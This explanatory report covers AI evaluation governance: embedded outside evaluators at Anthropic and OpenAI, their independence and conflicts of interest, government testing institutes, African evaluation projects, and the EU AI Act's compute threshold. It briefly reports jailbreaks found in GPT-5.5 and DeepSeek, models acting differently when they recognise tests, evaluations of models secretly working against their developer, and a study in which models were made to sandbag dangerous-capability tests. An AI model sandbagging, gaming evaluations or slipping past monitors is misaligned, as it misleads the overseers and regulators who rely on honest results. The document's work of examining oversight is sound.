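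Reporters covering the safety index have often relied on the experts' standing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), a Reuters story, attributed the evaluation to an "independent panel of experts." The institute also treats the panel as the source of authority. It took its indicators for safety frameworks, along with evidence, from SaferAI, a smaller non-profit that also rates the same companies. But it left SaferAI's ratings out of the grading and had its own experts judge the companies afresh.

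## Who is accepted as an independent evaluator

The groups that produce the safety and transparency indexes can grade a company from public documents without its permission, but they can't watch it train a model or question its staff about an accident. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let some outsiders do both. People then argued about which outsiders were independent enough to be believed, and the companies had a large say because they chose whom to admit.

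### Promises to let outsiders in

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same. Until then, outside groups had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model it uses internally. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the attack supports it.

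On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump unveiled. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Because an ordinary audit would satisfy this pledge, it was weaker than what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised.

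A company can also gain from outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists building trust in the company's own tests and safeguards as one reason for inviting outsiders. Outside testing builds that trust only if the public thinks the evaluator would report bad news. A company therefore has more reason to want an evaluator with a reputation for independence than to want one that will embarrass it.

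### Rules written by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had already tried to define a proper outside evaluation by setting minimum conditions in its 2025 standard, AEF-1. Evaluators must at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally can also study its internal workings. They need enough time and computing power, and the freedom to choose their methods and present their results. The standard also lists questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest that evaluators can answer publicly.

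SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, published its answers after examining GPT-6 Astra. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio reported that it got four and reduced the scope of its work. The standard couldn't make OpenAI allow more time, but it gave SecureBio a reason to disclose how little time it had.

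Other evaluators have similar problems. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them.

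After the September promises, the forum published an open letter on embedded evaluators, which called on companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators also objected, in an open letter, to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. A rule against such business would benefit small research groups by excluding some of the big consulting firms that compete with them, but it is sensible. Since 2002, after the Enron scandal, American law has similarly barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

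### Who got in, and who may publish

In mid-September, Anthropic chose Accenture, one of those consulting firms, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it may not depend on Anthropic's money, but a damaging report could still hurt a product it helps to sell.

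METR got much deeper access to Anthropic in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

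Few evaluators have such good terms. Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish, while those at the middle level can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is at the top level. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks.

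Even at the top level, an evaluator's right to publish its conclusions may leave readers with little to check, as with METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the main terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; restrictions on publishing what staff say |
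| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and fix training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Zvi thought the four evaluators were good choices but argued that the terms of their agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff exchange messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is plausible because the accord is much weaker than Altman's promise.

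The restriction on publishing what staff say could hide a lot from readers. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that some information was missing, but not what it was.

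Staff may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

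The appointments give little support to the idea that organisations become accepted evaluators by defining a famous metric. METR has its time horizon, but Accenture and Goodfire have no comparably famous measure. Neither of the companies making the appointments has named Epoch AI, Arena or the ARC Prize Foundation as an embedded evaluator, although their tests are among the best known in AI. The companies may want different skills, since writing hard mathematics problems does little to prepare someone to investigate a training run.

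### Shared donors and former colleagues

Most of these evaluators are non-profits, and METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argued that this is not enough to make them independent. On his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. An evaluator may therefore share interests with a company that has never paid it. Many of the charities belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money and has spent heavily on AI risk.

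METR's own disclosures support part of this. In a report that NPR quotes, METR stated that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with unreleased models and has free use of the companies' products. It rents or shares space at Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people who worked on the evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff.

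Bak-Coleman's examples of individual careers are weaker evidence. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the forum, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for a philanthropic organisation. But Hedley also helped lead a public campaign against OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, so a former job at a company doesn't show that someone will judge it leniently. Bak-Coleman also cites Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who once advised Transluce, but this connects two evaluators with each other, not with a company. Neither career shows that a charity created an evaluator, and a chart of connections can't show whether any connection changed a finding.

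These ties could bias an evaluator in either direction. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a report that makes its models look safe, while a donor who fears extinction might prefer an alarming one. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in a year could suit both donors, because it made the company look powerful and the danger look close. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", so he may distrust some evaluators' outlook as well as their funding. People who share that outlook will probably trust the evaluators more easily, as with Freedom House's ratings.

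METR's written policy on conflicts of interest requires staff to record the details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the work. METR then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read this record would have materially less trust in the assessment. The test is demanding, but METR judges the result itself. The passage that Bak-Coleman quotes also concerns individual staff, whereas his main complaint is about how whole organisations are funded.

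Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would probably be suspicious. But the comparison works best when a company pays for research into its own product, and a donation from a shareholder is a more distant connection. Bak-Coleman expects replies that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the appearance of independence matters as well as the reality. He cites no survey of whether the public distrusts these evaluators.

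A practical defence of the evaluators is that few other people could do the job. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, says the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably had some contact with the companies. That is a good reason to tolerate some personal ties and disclose them, but it doesn't excuse Accenture's sales partnership, which has nothing to do with a shortage of experts.

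Replacing the donors would be difficult too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* called philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. It proposed that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. A company could no longer punish an evaluator by cancelling its fee, but evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, so Bak-Coleman probably wouldn't consider them independent.

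### What access can show

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that these arrangements produce useful results. An evaluator with complete access can still miss serious problems. Suppose a model seriously misbehaves in one out of every 10,000 internal tasks. An evaluator who reads the records of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks has only about a 10% chance of finding a case, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If the company selects the records, it could leave out the bad cases, so even 30,000 clean records might not show that misbehavior is rare.

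Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the test setting. But he also thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Evaluations can therefore answer some important questions, but we can't tell which ones from the fact that an evaluator is independent.

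Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities* summarises an argument by its co-founder, Gabriel Alfour, that a trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it. The embedded evaluators can report what they find at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they cannot stop a release.

### Government evaluators

A government body doesn't need donations or fees from the companies it tests, but it may still need their cooperation. Ministers set up Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 without a statute, and they can change what it does without asking Parliament. In 2025 they renamed it, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and narrowed its focus.

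The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show that even an accepted evaluator may be unable to reach a judgement on a model. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) called the institute a trusted evaluator with "immense technical expertise", but concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

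In its published guidance, UK AISI asks evaluators to report enough detail for others to replicate their results. Replication would reduce the need to trust the evaluator, but outsiders can't rerun a test on a model that only the company and the institute can use.

The American institute was running its own tests by November 2024, but it also arranged to share the work with Scale AI. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale announced that the two would develop tests together, and that developers could take them through Scale and choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale had already helped create the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, which it mentioned in the announcement. This is one of the better examples of a metric's definer later receiving an official role, although Scale's other work may have mattered as much, and the announcement is the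 company's own account. In June 2025 Meta, whose AI models Scale might have to evaluate, bought 49% of the company.

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also tested Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that when testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model it had examined complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates. The centre is part of NIST, which seemed neutral in the speech tests of the 1980s because it had no system in the contest. It still has none, but DeepSeek could reasonably object that the American government wants American companies to win. However, anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run similar tests, so critics don't have to rely on the centre's result.

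### Kenya and the joint tests

Governments have also tested models together, but without equal control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, by Sumaya Nur Adan and colleagues, covers three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes and 12 AI evaluation projects involving Africa. It examines who held design authority over each test and who held infrastructure authority over the resources behind it. It divides design authority into setting the rules and contributing content under rules set by others.

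The researchers searched for African projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers separately coded who held each kind of authority in each project, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They also made 29 records of what individual institutes did in the joint tests. The combinations they found were:

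| Name | Who designs the test | Who controls the infrastructure | African projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or none used | 5 |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | 3 |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | 0 (found only in the joint tests) |

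Kenya's institute took part in two of the joint exercises and helped to make a metric, but gained little authority over it. In February 2025 it checked and analysed models' answers in Kiswahili. That July, in an exercise on AI agents, it also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Apart from the institutes leading the exercise, only one other contributed new tasks. But Singapore led that part of the exercise, ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the instructions for scoring them. Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors, but the published records show no right for Kenya to run the tests again.

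The African projects follow a similar pattern. AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, designed its own evaluation but relied on temporary computing credits from Google and OpenAI, and the study rated its independence as partial. A lack of expensive equipment doesn't explain every case. In one project, researchers in Barcelona used a single ordinary graphics card to train an AI model on ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. No African institution had a documented role in the design or analysis.

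Adan and colleagues conclude that design authority alone never gave African evaluators more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The study also relies on public documents, which may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than everyone else's. As far as the records show, Canada ran no models in the joint tests either, so national poverty can't be the whole explanation, and both countries may have chosen their roles.

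The study also suggests that the tests worked worst for those with the least control. In the July exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The researchers do not claim that lack of control caused this, and their appendix gives a reason to doubt it. In the February exercise, the scorer did worst on Japanese, disagreeing with reviewers 18.9% of the time, even though Japan was one of the leaders and ran its own tests.

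The study treats a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, because the donor can't withdraw it at will. It treats credits from a technology company as only partly under the evaluator's control. Only two projects received a high rating for independence. SAfriSenti used South African universities' own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers, with no outside funding. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, was rated highly because the study counted its Hewlett Foundation grant as under its control. Someone who distrusts donors as much as Bak-Coleman does might rate Sunbird AI lower.

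## The EU's compute threshold for AI models

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from AI companies, test their models, order models off the market, and fine companies for breaking the EU's AI Act. The Act's strictest duties for AI models apply to those with "systemic risk", and a model usually enters that class because of the amount of computation used to train it. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimals.

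The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission does not treat that level of capability as fixed. It rises whenever a better model comes out, but the threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate training compute, the amount of calculation that went into a model. The simpler one works for many large language models:

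training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the model. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about

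6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

so it is over the line. The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The guidelines use a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip. At half that speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about 28 days to train the imaginary model.

Companies must also count other computing that improved the model before its release. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. Companies can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. If the new model learned to imitate the answers of a larger "parent" model (distillation), they can also leave out the computing used to train the parent.

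The Commission accepts a company's estimate of compute if the company believes it is accurate to within 30%. A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 might have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, so the classification of a model near the threshold can depend on how the company calculated its estimate.

### Getting into the class and out of it

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also

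- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack.

Releasing the model as open source does not remove these duties.

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins. When it does, it can argue that the model is an exception. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark scores, or forecast scores if the model is unfinished. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

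Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026, the Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the quality of the training data, the number of users and the model's autonomy. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new reasons.

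Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. EU lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left the threshold at 10^25.

### Where the number came from

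*Recital 111*, which gives the official reasons for the rule, explains why lawmakers chose to measure compute but not why they set the "initial threshold" at 10^25. Lawmakers most likely chose that figure to cover the leading models of the time. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, when outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25.

American officials chose a higher figure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. The hypothetical model would need more than eight times as much training compute to reach it.

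The European Commission also set a lower threshold to help companies tell whether a model is general-purpose at all. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed 10^22 operations, then chose 10^23 after a month of public consultation. The Commission explained that the examples below the new figure were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. The number therefore depended on whose models the Commission wanted to regulate, which no measurement could have settled.

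The Commission's examples show that training compute is only loosely related to model size. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the lower threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, while one with only 600 million parameters is above it because its developer trained it on about 11 times as much text.

### Why count computing

Compute is attractive mainly because companies know it early. They have to reserve chips before training starts, when there is no model to benchmark, so they can warn the Commission in advance. Compute is also easier to agree on than whether a model is "dangerous". Two engineers with the same records should get roughly the same figure, whatever they think of AI risk. Outsiders rarely have those records, though, and some developers have stopped publishing their training compute. The Commission can demand the figures, but the public mostly has to trust it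 to check them.

Critics object that training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. It is an even less direct measure of danger, which also depends on what the model learned and who can use it. A small amount of extra training on a subject such as virology could make a model more dangerous. Yet under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the imaginary model, a third would be 4 × 10^24 operations.

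Better methods also weaken the link between training compute and ability. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability. A model that took 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 2.2 × 10^24 in 2025, well below the threshold. Distillation can have a similar effect, since the parent model's training doesn't count. As chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models cross the threshold. The Commission could raise it to exclude them, but then even more of the efficient models would fall below it.

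The count also stops when the company releases the model, though many models now do better if they spend longer on each answer. OpenAI's o3 scored higher on ARC Prize's test when it used more compute to answer, even though its training compute was the same.

Defenders of the threshold can argue that it only decides which models deserve a closer look. The most advanced models still tend to need enormous amounts of training compute, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that looks dangerous. This defense works if the Commission has the staff to find such models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people. That unit has to notice a dangerous model below the threshold and make the case for designating it, whereas a company with a model above the threshold has to show that its model is an exception.

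### The law's reliance on benchmarks

A model enters the class because of the compute used to train it, but its provider will probably need benchmark results to get it out. The Act also provides for the Commission to add benchmarks to the threshold over time, and gives a scientific panel and a board of national representatives a part in developing them. This could give private test makers a good deal of influence. If the Commission accepted a FrontierMath score as evidence that a model was not among the most advanced, for instance, Epoch AI's choice of questions would affect a company's legal duties.

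The Commission's own researchers have given it reasons to be careful about relying on benchmarks. For *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Maria Eriksson and six colleagues reviewed about 100 studies published between 2014 and 2024 that criticised benchmarks, and sorted the problems into nine groups. In one study, a model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays was actually recognising the chest drains doctors had inserted to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when images showing drains were excluded. Another study found that only four of 24 language-model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to repeat the results. Eriksson and her colleagues concluded that benchmarks were not ready to be policymakers' main assurance that AI is safe.

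All seven authors work at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which also assembled experts to advise on classifying models. They stated that their views were not the Commission's. Their criticism is more credible in one way because it complicates a law their employer has to enforce. But they also called for standard methods of deciding which benchmarks regulators can trust and presented their review as a first step towards them, so they were arguing for work their own institution could do. They started from well-cited critical papers, followed the references, and kept only studies whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks. This is a sensible way to identify possible problems with benchmarks, but it can't show how common they are.

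One problem the review describes is especially awkward for the EU's rules, because a company normally wants its model to score well but has a reason to want a low score if it hopes to escape the systemic-risk class. In a 2024 study that the review cites, researchers got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while doing as well as usual on harmless ones. They could also train models to aim for a particular score. Training compute is a cruder measure, but it has the advantage that a model can't lower it by giving wrong answers. Cheating would be risky for the company, because the Commission can reverse an exemption granted on misleading information. The company would also struggle to tell the Commission that its model was mediocre while advertising it as the best in the world.

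### Borrowing the authority of standards

The Act also relies on technical standards. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* quotes the requirement to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools". Under *Article 55*, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the obligations that the standard covers. European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request. Their members are national standards organisations, and companies supply many of the experts who draft them.

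A company can instead follow an approved code of practice or persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. Independent experts wrote the current code after a public consultation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

People accept standards partly because of how standards bodies make them. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) gives the example of the International Organization for Standardization, which has strict voting procedures and rules for balancing interests and handling objections. Most of its standards are voluntary, so they would fail if the affected companies thought the process was rigged. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies talk about their own evaluations as if they were standards, and so borrow this authority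 without following the procedures. Usually nobody votes on a benchmark before its release, and its makers need not consult the people a bad model could harm. In other industries, experts agree on a standard and then test whether products meet it, but in AI the test often comes first and replaces the agreement.

Abdu and Jacobs support this mostly with statements by companies and officials, which show how people present evaluations but not whether audiences believe them. For example, in testimony to the US Senate, Dario Amodei compared AI with cars and aeroplanes and said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. Abdu and Jacobs interpret his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation and putting industry experts at the centre of it. The testimony may have had that effect, but the review by Eriksson and colleagues suggests that Amodei was right about the tests.

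Standards bodies don't guarantee fairness either. Since about the 1980s, small groups of companies have often written standards among themselves to avoid slow negotiations with everyone else, and large companies can push for complicated standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge this and don't think making evaluations more like standards would be enough.

The EU's AI Act required companies to use standardised protocols from August 2025, before there was agreement on what those protocols should be. In its guidelines, the Commission expected outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first and offered to work out a common approach if necessary.

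### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska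 chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

In September, after AI agents had attacked other companies, a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised that possibility over specific incidents before. In October, the Commission was still reviewing the companies' answers. As of early December, its known steps were questions and reviews, and it had announced no fine or recall.

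In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen suggested that companies' warnings about how dangerous their models are could be marketing, but added that a company that believes its system is very dangerous shouldn't release it. The compute threshold can't help her decide which warnings to believe, because it classifies models by compute regardless of how dangerous they are.

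### Who can answer back

A company has to notify the Commission about a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, even if it thinks the threshold is absurd. The law gives the company a reason to comply that doesn't depend on whether it agrees with the threshold. Buchanan and Keohane associate this kind of content-independent reason with authority, but here it comes from the legislature, not the number. Similarly, the US Army Corps of Engineers' benefit-cost ratio became binding because Congress made it a condition for building flood defences in 1936. Compliance also doesn't show that companies think the Commission is entitled to judge them, since refusing could cost them 3% of their turnover.

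The threshold still helps the Commission by letting it demand safety work from a company without first proving that the model is dangerous. The Commission can also answer charges that it is picking on American companies, because the same threshold applies to France's Mistral. It has also begun to use its legal position to influence how others test AI. The questions it sent in August included guidance on how outside evaluations should work. If evaluators adopt that guidance, the Commission will have gained authority over test design because of the office it already held, the reverse of gaining legitimacy by defining metrics.

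Companies have far stronger rights against the Commission than against a private organization that defines a metric. If the Commission plans to reject a company's arguments, it must first show the company a draft of the decision, give it access to the file and hear its reply. The Commission must also explain its decision, and the company can challenge it in the EU's courts. A developer that dislikes Arena's scoring can complain or leave, but it has no right to an answer. The protections against the Commission also slow the process. METR changed its time-horizon scale several times in 2026, while the EU's 10^25 threshold has stayed the same since negotiators agreed it in 2023. Some slowness is useful for a legal duty, because companies plan large training runs well in advance.

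Most of these rights belong to the companies that the European Commission regulates. Businesses that build products on another company's model can also complain to the Commission, and the Commission's scientific panel can raise an alert. But a member of the public who thinks a model below the threshold is dangerous has no comparable way to make the Commission designate it. The appeals process is therefore better at correcting classifications that are too strict than ones that are too lenient.
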